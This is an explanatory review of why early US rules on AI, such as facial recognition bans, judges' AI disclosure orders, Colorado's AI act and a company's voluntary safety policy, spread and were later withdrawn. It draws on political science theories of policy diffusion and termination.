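# Why some early AI rules spread and were later withdrawn

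## What counts as an AI rule spreading and ending

Most rules on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States are only a few years old, and they come from very different kinds of bodies. From 2019 through 2021, about two dozen state and local governments passed laws restricting facial recognition, software that matches one picture of a face against others, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2022). In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal trial judge in Texas, issued the first standing order on the use of AI in court filings. By November 2025, hundreds of state and federal judges had issued or amended their own instructions, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025). State legislatures wrote broader laws, and companies that build AI systems published voluntary safety promises.

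Some of these rules did not last. New Orleans loosened its ban on police facial recognition, Colorado replaced its AI law before the law took effect, and the AI company Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. Other rules have stayed in place, and new ones have been added.

Political scientists use "diffusion" to mean that the earlier choices of others influence a body's choice of a rule. Adoption dates that fall close together do not establish diffusion. In June 2023 a New York court sanctioned two personal injury lawyers over a brief with fake, AI-generated case citations, and Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* describes that incident as the catalyst for several judges' orders. Judges who reacted to it separately would have issued orders at about the same time as judges who copied Judge Starr.

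### Who makes each kind of rule, and who can undo it

A standing order is a judge's general instruction for all cases before that judge. Starr's took the form of the *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. In it, the lawyer attests either that generative AI (software that produces new text or images on request) will not draft any part of any filing, or that a human will check whatever it drafts against print reporters or traditional legal databases.

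Barker (2024), himself a federal district judge, explains that individual judges may issue such orders for the cases before them, as long as the requirements don't conflict with federal statutes, the national rules of procedure or the district's local rules. They need neither a vote of their colleagues nor a public comment period. The main limit is that a judge cannot penalise a lawyer for breaching a requirement found only in a standing order unless the lawyer had actual notice of it in that particular case, and posting the order on a website is not enough. A judge can withdraw an order just as easily. Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Illinois, withdrew his AI order on his own authority almost a year after issuing it.

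Standing orders were also common before anyone applied them to AI. Barker surveyed the websites of all 94 federal districts in February 2023, some months before Starr's order, and found that 434 of the 603 active district judges, or 72 percent, had at least one standing order.

A local rule binds everyone in a judicial district and takes longer to make than a single judge's standing order, because a majority of the district's judges must adopt it after public notice and comment. Under Rule 83 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, it then stays in force until the court amends it or the judicial council of the circuit, a body of judges that oversees the federal courts of a region, strikes it down. Nobody has the same power over standing orders. When the Supreme Court gave the councils this role in the 1980s, the committee behind the change only hoped that districts would find ways to review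 single judges' orders.

Starr's own district, the Northern District of Texas, has such a rule. *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024) requires parties, effective that September, to disclose on the first page of a brief if they used generative AI to prepare it. A party who files a brief without the disclosure certifies that no part of it came from generative AI. Starr could withdraw his own certificate requirement alone, but withdrawing the local rule would take his colleagues' votes.

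Sources use the term "standing order" inconsistently, which complicates counting AI rules. A Judicial Conference report from U.S. Courts uses it mainly for district-wide orders that courts adopt without public comment. Law360 likewise reports a "standing order" from the judges of the Western District of North Carolina, who together required every brief to come with a certification that AI had not helped prepare it. Barker sorts rules by who issued them, regardless of label, which is safer because a judge who issued a rule alone can also withdraw it alone.

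A state statute needs a majority in both chambers of the legislature and, usually, the governor's signature. The legislature can undo it the same way, sometimes quickly. The Colorado bill that replaced the state's AI law went from introduction to signature in thirteen days. A court can also undo a statute by holding that it violates the constitution or that federal law on the same matter overrides it (preemption).

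A ban on a police technology is a city ordinance or a state statute, so the council or legislature that passed it can repeal it. In most states, the legislature can also override a city's ban. Unlike other laws, these bans restrict a branch of government that has regular access to lawmakers and can argue for repeal on public safety grounds. In New Orleans, police superintendent Shaun Ferguson asked the council to repeal its ban when homicide reports over two years were 67 percent above those of the two years before. That rise is not evidence about the ban, which had been in force for only part of the period. A ban can also be partial from the start. Virginia's 2021 ban applied to local and campus police but not to the state police.

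The fourth kind of rule is a company's voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law compels it to keep. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its AI models, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A company can rewrite its promise without anyone else's agreement, and the only penalty it might face is damage to its reputation. But voluntary commitments can lead to laws, which a company cannot rewrite. Williams and Freund note that these frameworks served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

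### The ways a rule ends

Repeal is the removal of a law by the body that passed it. Colorado's lawmakers repealed their 2024 AI act but reenacted it with new requirements in place of the old provisions, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Rescission is the withdrawal of an order by the court or official responsible for it. For example, Florida's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit Courts rescinded an order on AI in filings a few months after issuing it, in *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (2026).

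The withdrawal of an AI rule does not always mean that courts stopped regulating the problem behind it. In Florida, the state Supreme Court amended a statewide rule so that anyone who signs a filing vouches that the legal authorities in it exist and are accurately cited. Lower courts then lost the power to impose their own AI disclosure or certification rules. One circuit's order ended, but the statewide duty is aimed at the same problem.

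Replacement by a narrower rule keeps part of the original. In 2022, Virginia's lawmakers lifted the ban on local police use of facial recognition and allowed the technology for listed purposes (Insurance Journal, 2022). Softening weakens a rule by turning a duty into a request, a recommendation or a goal, sometimes with little change to its wording. Anthropic's earlier policy presented a demanding security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing its models, as the company's own commitment. Since February 2026, that standard has been a recommendation to the whole industry.

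If legislators do nothing, a rule with an expiry date ends without a vote against it, whereas an ordinary statute stays in force. California's three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired this way on 1 January 2023, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee.

A law is invalidated when a court strikes it down. In August 2025, federal judge John Mendez held that federal law preempted an entire California statute requiring large platforms to block deceptive election content, as Adams (2025) reported in *Musk Wins California Free Speech Court Ruling on Digitally Altered Videos*. Later that month he struck down a second California law, on AI-generated election deepfakes, this time on free speech grounds, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). The lawmakers had not changed their minds in either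 case, so invalidation gives some information about constitutional limits but very little about whether lawmakers came to regret a law.

A delay does not by itself count as an ending, because it changes when a rule takes effect but leaves the text in place. Colorado's legislature moved the start of its AI act from 1 February to 30 June 2026 (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *SB 25B-004*, 2025), then replaced the act before the new date arrived, so the original requirements never bound any company. This sequence counts as one ending, although it included a delay, a repeal and a replacement, each of which made news.

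### Proposals that never became rules

A body can withdraw only a rule it has adopted. In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed that lawyers certify either that they had not used AI to draft a filing or that a human had reviewed the AI's text for accuracy. Many lawyers replied that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings, and in June 2024 the court announced that it would not adopt the rule. The UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) describes the episode. Because no lawyer ever had to sign the certificate, the proposal does not count as a withdrawn rule, as Fuentes's order does, and it has no bearing on how long adopted rules survive.

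The same goes for two draft rules on evidence derived from AI, which a federal advisory committee declined to advance in May 2026, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* (2026). In California, the body camera ban lapsed, which was an ending. A bill to bring it back, which the ACLU of Northern California's *Pass the Freedom from Face Surveillance Act (AB 1034)* lists as inactive, was a failed proposal. Counting both would count the same loss twice.

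Failed proposals matter to the study of how rules spread because a decision not to adopt a rule can influence others. Several law scholars told Law360 that they hoped the Fifth Circuit's decision against adopting one would lead other courts to hold back. Attempts to weaken a rule can also fail. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, recounts that the state's legislature tried and failed to amend its AI act in the 2025 regular session, so at that point the act had survived a challenge.

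### Five explanations

Researchers give several explanations for why bodies adopt and drop rules. Learning means adopting or dropping a rule because of evidence about its effects, at home or elsewhere. Emulation means adopting a rule because respected or similar bodies have it, without evidence that it works. Competition means adopting or dropping a rule to avoid losing business, residents or market position to others. Coercion means adopting or dropping a rule under pressure from a more powerful body. In symbolic politics, lawmakers or officials adopt a rule mainly to show concern or take a position, whatever its practical effect.

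Real cases seldom fit a single category. The law firm Taft notes in *Colorado Act Legislation* that many technology firms warned that Colorado's AI act would lead companies to avoid doing business in the state, which suggests competition. But EPIC reports that the federal Department of Justice had also moved to join a lawsuit against the act, a sign of coercion. A governor who signs a repeal under both pressures need not say which mattered more, and may not know.

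### Why famous reversals are a poor guide

News coverage can make withdrawals seem more common than they are, because reporters write about a city dropping its ban but not about a city keeping one for another year. The title of Metz's *First, they banned facial recognition. Now they're not so sure* suggests a general change of heart, but the article describes the technology's return in "a handful of locations", including New Orleans and Virginia. Reuters counted about two dozen governments that had passed restrictions by the end of 2021.

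The trackers that lawyers use do not solve this problem, because they were built to help people comply with rules, not to record what later happened to the rules. Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, a law firm's database, has 161 entries under required disclosure or verification and five under prohibition of AI. Its categories overlap and mix general rules with rulings in single cases, and none is for withdrawn orders. Law360's list has a column for the date of each order but none for the date it ended.

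There is also a bias in the other direction, probably a smaller one, because some endings go unannounced. A judge can remove a paragraph from a web page without telling anybody, and a standing order no longer matters once the judge who issued it leaves the bench.

Survival also means little for a rule that is only a few weeks old. *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) reported in December 2026 that a judge had barred lawyers from using AI to compose answers during hearings, after catching one who did it. That order is in force, but it is too new to show whether it will last. The hazard accounts for age by measuring the probability that a rule ends in a given period if it has survived until then. Calculating it requires the adoption date of every rule, including those never changed, and the ending date of those that ended. Suppose, for illustration, that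 a group of courts had 20 AI orders in force at the start of one year and 200 at the start of a later year, and that judges withdrew four in each year. Newspapers would report four withdrawals both times, but the yearly hazard would have fallen from one in five to one in fifty.

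## Theories of why rules spread

Jack Walker, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, began the modern study of how laws spread among the American states. While supervising student interns in the state capital, he noticed that lawmakers often asked agency officials whether other states had set a precedent for a programme under review. Baumgartner (2006) recounts this in *The Diffusion of Innovations Among the American States* and adds that Walker was also struck by the rise of national professional communities, whose members exchanged ideas mainly with one another and not with people in local politics.

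Walker's 1969 article compared when states adopted 88 programmes. He counted a programme as an innovation if it was new to the state that adopted it, even if many other states already had it. Later writers often cite him only for the claim that innovations spread fast, but Baumgartner points out that Walker was just as interested in programmes that did not spread and in states that were proud to come last.

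According to Boehmke and Skinner (2012), Walker wanted researchers to study the original decision to adopt a policy instead of yearly changes in its budget or scope. That choice still limits the field. In the studies of lotteries and smoking rules described below, a state or city drops out of the data once it adopts, so a later repeal does not affect the results. Such studies can show why rules spread, but anything they imply about how long rules last is an inference that researchers have to test separately, as Craig Volden later did with abandoned policies.

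### What a neighbour's law changes

Two neighbouring states may pass the same law within a year of each other because one influenced the other, or because both were short of money. Berry and Berry (1990) put both kinds of cause into one model in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, which studied the spread of state lotteries after New Hampshire introduced one in 1964. They estimated the probability that a state without a lottery would adopt one in a given year, for each of the 48 continental states and each year through 1986. This probability is again a hazard, but of adoption instead of ending.

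A neighbouring state's law might matter for several reasons. Officials cannot easily predict what a new programme will do, but they can learn from a nearby state's experience. An unpopular policy is easier to defend if nearby states already have it, and voters who see a popular one across the border may want it too. With lotteries, states also compete for revenue, because people who live near a border can cross it to buy tickets.

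States adopted a lottery in only 3 percent of the state-years in the data, but a state was more likely to adopt one when more of its bordering states had one, even after controlling for income, religion, party control, state finances and elections. The model could not show which of the reasons explained this. Lutter's *The adoption of lotteries in the United States* extended the period to 2007 and found signs of both competition and growing social acceptance.

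### Four mechanisms in one set of cities

In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Shipan and Volden tried to separate the reasons why rules spread. They followed the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, or young people's access to tobacco.

They call emulation "imitation" and distinguish it from learning by what officials pay attention to. Officials who learn look at the policy and its consequences, while officials who imitate look at the government that has the policy and try to resemble it. For example, a child who avoids a hot stove after seeing someone burned has learned, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did has imitated.

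A list of adoption dates does not show what officials were thinking, so Shipan and Volden built a stand-in for each mechanism:

- For learning, they used the share of the state's population that already lived in places with the same kind of restriction.
- For imitation, they checked whether the nearest larger city had the restriction.
- For competition, they added up the population of cities within ten miles that lacked it, relative to the city's own population, since smokers might take their custom there.
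- For coercion, they recorded whether the state had a law of its own and whether that law barred cities from making rules.

All four mattered. A state law that preempted local rules cut a city's odds of adopting one by 94 percent. A one-standard-deviation increase in the competition measure cut those odds by a third. Shipan and Volden found no sign that cities also stayed without a rule to draw customers from cities that had one.

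When imitation was tested alone, a city was three times as likely to adopt a rule if its nearest larger neighbour had one. Accounting for the other mechanisms cut the estimated effect by more than half, mainly because of the learning measure. A study that tests only one explanation can therefore greatly overstate its effect.

The effect of imitation also faded fastest. When Shipan and Volden replaced each measure with its value two years earlier, the imitation effect fell by nearly half and barely remained statistically significant, while the effects of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. They had predicted this, reasoning that officials who only want to resemble a leading city either act quickly or find another way to do so. The result concerns how long a leading city's example prompts new adoptions, so it does not show that copied rules don't last long.

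A larger neighbour's rule had less effect on bigger cities. It raised the odds of adoption by 59 percent in a city of 50,000 people and by 34 percent in a city of 500,000, and the effect disappeared at about 1.2 million.

The learning measure is the least convincing of the four. It records how much opportunity officials had to learn, whether or not they looked at any evidence. Shipan and Volden defend it for smoking rules because researchers had shown that such rules worked and hardly any city had repealed one. They concede that where evidence of success is thin, it would be harder to tell what officials learn from other governments. The evidence for AI rules is thin. A judge who reads fifty colleagues' orders on AI may find no evidence that any of them reduced the number of fake citations.

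Why a rule was adopted should affect when it ends. A rule that officials adopted on good evidence should survive an isolated bad report but end when bad reports accumulate. A rule adopted because of competition should last while rivals keep theirs, so such rules should end in groups, as they were adopted. Under coercion, a higher body decides whether a rule survives, whatever the adopter thinks of it. Florida's lower courts lost their AI disclosure rules this way.

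According to Gilardi (2016), most scholars now agree that the main types of mechanism are learning, emulation and competition. Coercion is not on that list, but it was the strongest influence in the smoking study, and it belongs in any account of why rules end.

### Adoption for legitimacy

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) explain copying differently in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argue that organisations take up practices that society has come to regard as proper because these practices bring legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not they work. A company needs safety rules and No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, even if nobody enforces them. It may pay for economic forecasts that nobody reads because they reassure investors and, if a plan fails, help managers show that they followed a prudent procedure.

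Practices of this kind tend to become separated from the work they are supposed to govern, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Close inspection would expose the gap, so managers keep goals vague, leave the work to professionals and collect little data on results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals treat patients and try to ignore cure rates.

This is a reason to expect copied rules to last, since a rule that nobody evaluates won't get a bad report. Meyer and Rowan predict that organisations which justify themselves by evaluations are less likely to survive than those that people take for granted. But they offer no data for this hypothesis, and it concerns whole organisations, not single rules. It also applies only where the surrounding institutions are well established, and hardly anyone took a rule on AI for granted in 2023. Until people do, a copied rule's legitimacy probably depends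 on respected bodies having the same rule, and could disappear if they dropped it.

In *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of a 1983 article, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) ask why organisations in the same field grow alike even as their leaders try to change them. They describe three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from bodies with power over the organisation. Mimetic pressure leads managers who are unsure what to do to copy others. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members share training and standards. Mimetic and normative pressure both produce emulation, but normative pressure does not require a particular example to copy. Judges belong to a single profession, so a rule could spread among them because it came to seem the responsible thing to have, even if no judge was copying another in particular.

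Similar rules are weak evidence for any of these theories. *Isomorphism Diffusion and Decoupling*, a later review, notes that many researchers treated similarity among organisations as a cause of diffusion, when it is only a possible result. Gilardi likewise distinguishes diffusion from convergence, in which policies become more alike for any reason.

### Symbolic politics

While Meyer and Rowan explain what an organisation gains from looking proper, theories of symbolic politics explain what the public gets from a law. The classic source, Murray Edelman's *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), argues that regulatory laws often reassure a worried public while well-organised interests, which follow the details, keep most of the material benefits. Once people feel that the government has dealt with a threat, they stop pressing for action, and few notice if enforcement is weak.

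The timing of adoptions is some evidence of this motive. Berry and Berry found that states were most likely to adopt lotteries in years when they elected a governor and least likely in the year after, which suggests that politicians time popular measures to win votes. But this timing doesn't show that a law is symbolic, because politicians also want credit for laws that work, and a lottery raises real money. Whether a law has penalties, a budget and an agency to enforce it is better evidence of symbolism.

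A purely symbolic law may last a long time, because few people oppose a law that binds nobody and legislators gain little by repealing it. When a law is about to take effect and impose real duties, the companies it covers have a reason to fight it, while the public it reassured may have stopped paying attention. On this account, rules with real duties but shallow support should be most at risk of withdrawal shortly before enforcement begins.

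### The traces each explanation should leave

Any difference between these accounts should show in when bodies act, the wording they choose and the reasons they give. The table lists what to expect under each account.

| Explanation | Dates | Wording | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Gaps long enough for effects to appear, with adoptions continuing for years | Changes that correct faults in earlier versions | Results, at home or elsewhere |
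| Emulation | A burst soon after a respected body acts | Passages that repeat the leader's text, even where they fit badly | The names of bodies that already have the rule |
| Competition | Soon after a move by a neighbour or direct rival | Exemptions and thresholds that match the rival's | Loss of business, residents or customers |
| Coercion | Close to a deadline or decision of the higher body | Terms from the higher body's own text | Legal duty, funding or a threatened lawsuit |
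| Symbolic politics | Soon after a publicised incident, or before an election | Broad aims with few penalties and little money | Concern about the incident, with little about results |

No single column is enough to show why a rule spread. A burst of adoptions, for example, can come from coercion as well as emulation. When North Carolina preempted local smoking rules, the law gave localities three months to pass their own. They passed 89 in that time, compared with 16 in all the years before, according to a study that Shipan and Volden cite. Someone who saw only the dates might conclude that the localities were copying one another.

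Shared wording is better evidence that one body read another's rule, as Judge Jeffrey Cole in Illinois evidently did when he took wording from Judge Starr. But it doesn't show why the second body adopted the rule, since an official who has studied a rule's effects may still copy its text to save time.

The reasons given for a rule can spread with it. Gilardi, Shipan and Wüest (2021), in *Policy Diffusion*, studied how people in each American state described smoking restrictions. Some descriptions depended on how common the restrictions already were among the states that influenced that state. An official who cites results elsewhere may therefore be repeating an argument that arrived with the rule. Reasons are most useful when they are specific enough to check, such as a figure from a named city.

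### Independent decisions that look like diffusion

A more basic objection is that adopters may not have influenced one another at all. Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) argued that states facing similar problems, each learning only from its own experience, can produce the adoption patterns that researchers take as evidence of diffusion.

Their solution is to look for behaviour that arises only when states learn from one another. In their formal model, for example, a state can hold back during a first period while others experiment, then use the results in a second. A state that learns only from its own experience gains nothing by waiting. If states do learn from one another, some bodies that have the problem and the means to act should deliberately delay until results come in from elsewhere.

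Adam (2016), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, tested the objection with a computer simulation of 49 imaginary states on a grid. All the states began with the less effective of two policies and could switch at each of ten steps. In one version, states judged the policies only by their own experience, and in the other they relied mainly on their neighbours'. Adam ran each version 100 times with accurate information about how well the policies worked and 100 times with errors in that information.

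When states had accurate information, the two versions were easy to tell apart, because about 20 percent of the independent states ended up with the better policy, compared with more than 90 percent of those that watched their neighbours. When the information contained errors, independent states switched more readily, and adopters formed clusters on the map in both versions. A standard statistical test then wrongly detected neighbours' influence among the independent states.

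Reversals distinguished the two versions much more clearly. When the information contained errors, independent states changed policy twice in only 4 of 4,900 cases. States that watched their neighbours changed twice in about 32 percent of cases and three times in about 31 percent, although each change made the next one harder. Adam's explanation is that states that watch others keep finding options that seem better. Adam concludes that a government that repeatedly changes policy without any change in who governs is probably responding to what others do.

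Adam reports that the results hold over a broad range of settings, but they apply only partly to AI rules. In the simulation, only experience with the policies can cause a reversal. Real legislatures also face lawsuits and lobbying, as Colorado's did before it replaced its AI act, and a reversal under such pressure is not evidence of learning from neighbours.

### Informational cascades

The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explain why many people can settle on the same choice and then suddenly abandon it. In an informational cascade, people decide one after another, and at some point it becomes sensible for each person to follow earlier choices regardless of their own information. From then on, more people follow, but their choices add no new information.

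Suppose judges considering a certification rule start out thinking it has a 0.5 probability of working. If the rule works, a report from a court that has tried it will be good with probability 0.7. If it doesn't work, the report will still be good with probability 0.4, since fake citations may have fallen for some other reason. By Bayes' rule, one good report raises the judges' probability that the rule works to (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.64.

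If five courts adopt the rule because they all read that one report, their adoptions add no evidence, so the belief should stay at 0.64. A bad report has probability 0.3 if the rule works and 0.6 if it does not, so a single bad report halves the odds and cuts the belief to 0.47, slightly below where it began.

If each of the five courts had instead tried the rule and produced its own good report, the belief would be 0.94. One bad report would lower it to 0.89, and it would take five bad reports to bring it below 0.5. The copied rule should therefore be much easier to reverse, even though both rules have five adopters.

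Courts can end up in this position without anybody copying blindly. Suppose that they decide in turn, that each has one private report on the rule, and that each adopts the rule if it thinks the rule is more likely good than not. If the first two adopt, the third can infer that both had good reports, which puts the probability that the rule is good at 0.75. Even if the third court's own report is bad, the probability is still 0.60, so it adopts. Every later court adopts for the same reason, whatever its own report, so these later reports never influence anyone.

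If a rule does not work, the first two courts will still both have good reports of it 16 times in 100 (0.4 × 0.4), and it will then spread to all the others. A rule that does work can also fail to spread. If the first court has a bad report and declines, the second should decline even with a good one, because it would put the chance that the rule works at only 0.47.

Such a cascade is fragile. After one bad report that every court can read, the next court with a bad report of its own would have a belief of 0.43 and refuse the rule.

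This fragility depends on officials knowing how little evidence lies behind the adoptions. An official who mistakes five copied adoptions for five separate reports will hold a belief of 0.94 where the evidence supports 0.64, and the first bad report will not change that belief much. The mistake is plausible, as Shipan and Volden note that policymakers may take wide adoption as evidence of success if nobody has since abandoned the policy. If officials reason this way, the first withdrawal may reduce their confidence more than any report, because they were relying on the fact that nobody had withdrawn.

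The argument also assumes, unlike Meyer and Rowan's, that officials care whether the rule works. If courts copied a rule as a shortcut to good information, evidence of failure should end it quickly. If they copied it to look responsible, the same evidence should have little effect, and the rule should last as long as having it looks responsible. Copied rules could therefore be fragile or durable, and the best way to tell which is to see what happens after the first clear evidence of failure.

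### Why bad policies spread

Shipan and Volden argue in *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)* (2021) that good policies spread and bad ones fall away only if states learn from one another. Learning requires experiments that others can observe, enough time, and policymakers with the expertise and incentives to use the results. It suffers when a policy is complex or fits badly with existing practice, when policymakers give in to political bias, or when institutions cannot build up expertise. States may then rely on competition, imitation and coercion, which can spread bad policies instead of good ones.

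A copied policy can still be a good one, but the adopter has not checked it, and a rule that suits one place may not suit another. The smoking study suggests that small governments are the most exposed to this risk, since their officials imitated larger neighbours more and learned less from other cities' experience.

Early AI rules gave judges and legislators little evidence to learn from. Other judges began issuing orders within months of Starr's, too soon for much evidence to accumulate. Even with more time, courts could have counted only the fake citations they caught, not those that a certificate prevented. Colorado's AI act offered still less evidence because it never took effect in its original form. Officials elsewhere could learn about the politics of passing such a law, and perhaps about the cost of preparing for it, but not whether its requirements worked.

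## Theories of why rules end or last

Dropping a rule is a separate decision from adopting one, and it has its own opponents. Political scientists began to study such decisions in the 1970s under the name "policy termination", the deliberate ending of a policy, programme or agency. Most of their cases are programmes with staff, budgets and clients, which are the usual obstacles to ending them. A judge's order on AI has none of these, so the research is mainly useful as a contrast, and such an order should be easier to end.

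### Why governments seldom end what they start

Eugene Bardach's *Policy Termination as a Political Process* (1976) is one of the founding articles on policy termination. According to Birchall's *Termination Theory and National Climate Change Mitigation Programs*, Bardach called termination "exceedingly difficult" and thought that officials rarely attempt it and rarely succeed. Sometimes a programme slowly loses resources until little is left. More often, a long political fight gets nowhere until new leaders take power and end the programme with a single decision.

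Bardach also saw ending a policy as part of adopting one, because officials often have to end or cut one policy to make room for another. Opponents of a rule therefore need a majority and a good argument, as its supporters once did, and they also face resistance from the people who now benefit from it. According to *The Dynamics of Policy Change*, most terminations lead to a successor policy, as when Colorado legislators replaced the state's AI act.

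DeLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, gave six reasons why government programmes live so long. Birchall sets them out as six obstacles:

- People dislike finding out that the thinking behind a programme was wrong. Japan went on isolating leprosy patients long after scientists knew that most did not need it, partly because many of the country's experts would not accept international advice.
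- Founders design programmes to outlast them. Politicians who expect to lose power try to protect their programmes from whoever comes next.
- A programme can change its purpose to survive. The March of Dimes, an American charity that fought polio, turned to other diseases once there was a vaccine.
- People with a stake in a programme organise to save it. Patients, staff and neighbours of a US leprosy hospital held off its closure for nearly 50 years.
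- The law slows endings down, because those affected have a right to due process.
- Ending a programme wastes what the government spent on setting it up, and a replacement costs money too.

A judge who withdraws a standing order on AI faces hardly any of these obstacles. No staff depend on the order, and it took only a few hours to set up. The judge only has to accept that it was unnecessary. Legislators trying to repeal a state AI law would face most of them if the law had an enforcement office and companies had already complied with it.

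Early studies probably overstated how rarely public organisations end. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) compared the organisations that existed at two dates, which misses any that started and closed in between, and its sample leaned towards durable ones. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, reviewed later studies and concluded that public organisations are far from immortal. But the studies disagree about what counts as an ending, and some include a change of name. Counts of AI rules have the same weaknesses. For example, comparing court websites at two dates a year apart would miss an order that a judge issued and withdrew in between.

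### Why officials end a programme

DeLeon (1982), in *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, named three rationales for ending a programme: saving money, inefficiency and political ideology. Ideology seemed to matter most, although officials prefer to talk about money and efficiency. The money argument can be weak even when officials make it sincerely. Cancelling nuclear plants in the Pacific Northwest saved public utilities money at first, but electricity rates were forecast to need a rise of 700 to 800 percent to cover the bonds.

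Birchall applied these rationales to New Zealand, where a new government in 2008 dropped two programmes for cutting the public sector's carbon emissions. Birchall interviewed the programmes' managers and designers and concluded that ideology was the main reason, though cost and inefficiency may have contributed. The interviews alone are not strong proof, because people who have lost a programme have some reason to blame politics. The timing supports their account, since the programmes ended after the change of government.

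Factors other than ideology also help explain why policies end. Kirkpatrick, Lester and Peterson (1999) studied the end of US federal revenue sharing in 1986 in *The Policy Termination Process*, and give weight to a programme's own characteristics as well as the political environment. The role of evidence is less certain. Scherlen (2012) argues in *The Never-Ending Drug War* that rational and economic arguments alone do not persuade politicians to end a policy, partly because of how politicians perceive the risks of ending it. But Volden (2016) found in *Failures* that American states were much more likely to abandon a welfare-to-work policy after it had failed in another state.

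### When ending becomes possible

If the obstacles are always there, they can't explain why a rule ends when it does. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments take up an idea when a recognised problem, an available solution and a favourable political climate come together during a brief "policy window". Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that the political climate can shift with something as small as a newly appointed judge. Iris Geva-May's *Riding the Wave of Opportunity* (2004) applied Kingdon's idea to how policies end. On this view, an unpopular rule can survive for years, then end within weeks once a new majority arrives and somebody has a replacement ready.

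Baumgartner (2025) writes that crises can break up settled policies but can also reinforce inertia or provoke symbolic responses. A crisis therefore does not always create an opportunity to end a rule.

In a 2007 article that Birchall summarises, Adam and colleagues combined opportunity and resistance in a simple grid. If politicians have a strong incentive to end an organisation and it can't resist, it ends. If it can resist, they reform it instead. If they have little incentive to end it, an organisation that can resist carries on as before, while one that can't survives only until somebody takes an interest in closing it. Many standing orders on AI are probably in that last position.

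### Status quo bias

In *Resistance to Reform*, the economists Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) asked why governments fail to adopt reforms that would make most people better off. Their answer also explains why some adopted reforms do not last. Their example is free trade, but they argue that the same reasoning applies to any reform whose winners and losers nobody can fully identify in advance. Businesses in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed trade liberalisation beforehand and became its firmest defenders afterwards.

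Suppose 100 voters are deciding on a reform, and 40 of them work in industries it will help and 60 in industries it will hurt. Each of the 40 gains 0.2. Of the 60, 20 will move into the growing industries and also gain 0.2, while the other 40 lose 0.2. The reform raises total income, and a majority of 60 gains from it. But if the 60 in the threatened industries do not know which of them will be able to move, each has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing it, an expected loss of about 0.067. All 60 therefore vote no, and the reform fails.

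Uncertainty can also help a reform pass that most people will regret. Suppose now that 10 voters are in the favoured industries and 90 in the threatened ones. Of the 90, 20 will gain 0.3 each and 70 will lose 0.067 each, but none of them knows which group they will be in, so each has an expected gain of about 0.015. All 100 vote yes, and 70 then find out that they have lost.

After the bad reform has passed, the 70 losers know who they are and can repeal it in a second vote. A second vote on the good reform has the same result as the first, because voters learned nothing when it failed. Some adopted reforms therefore end while rejected ones stay rejected, which produces a bias towards the status quo even though every voter is rational and none is averse to risk.

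The prospect of repeal increases opposition to reform. Workers must pay up front to retrain for a growing industry. If they expect the reform to last only one period, they may not recover the cost, so they vote against a reform they would have accepted if it were permanent.

Legislators can vote again on an AI law with a delayed start date before anyone has learned from experience who wins and who loses under it, so such a law fits neither example. In the model, a second vote without new information should have the same result as the first. If a legislature reverses itself before the law takes effect, the cause must be something other than experience with the law, such as a change in the majority, in the pressure on it, or in companies' estimates of compliance costs.

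### Rules that last because people invest in them

Ciccone's *Resistance to Reform* (2001), a reply to Fernandez and Rodrik, accepts their basic example but argues that it leaves out how people adapt. Once a reform is in force, more people move into the activities it favours and then vote to keep it. Suppose that 25 of the 70 losers in the example pay to move into a favoured industry. They would have been better off if the reform had never passed, but repeal would now make them worse off again. With the 30 original winners, they form a majority of 55 for keeping the reform.

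Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, built a theory on this mechanism. A policy gives its beneficiaries reason to act in ways that make it more valuable to them, so they will fight harder to keep it than they would have to get it. A lasting policy is therefore not necessarily a good one, since in their model a policy can persist even though another course would have left everyone at least as well off. They also use the theory to explain why conditions that an outside body attaches to its help can have permanent effects. A rule that a state adopts under federal pressure might likewise outlast the pressure if people have adapted to it.

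Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows American reforms after their passage and also treats investment as central to whether they last. Airline deregulation lasted partly because airlines rebuilt their route networks around it, and Congress closed the agency that had regulated fares, which made deregulation even harder to reverse. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 traded lower rates for fewer tax breaks, but it left few organised groups with a stake in keeping the bargain, and later Congresses added new breaks.

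Carhart (1975), in *The Relationship Between Termination of Policies and Contract Law*, points out that the beneficiaries of a government programme may also have enforceable rights if they made substantial changes, such as taking job training, because of what the programme promised.

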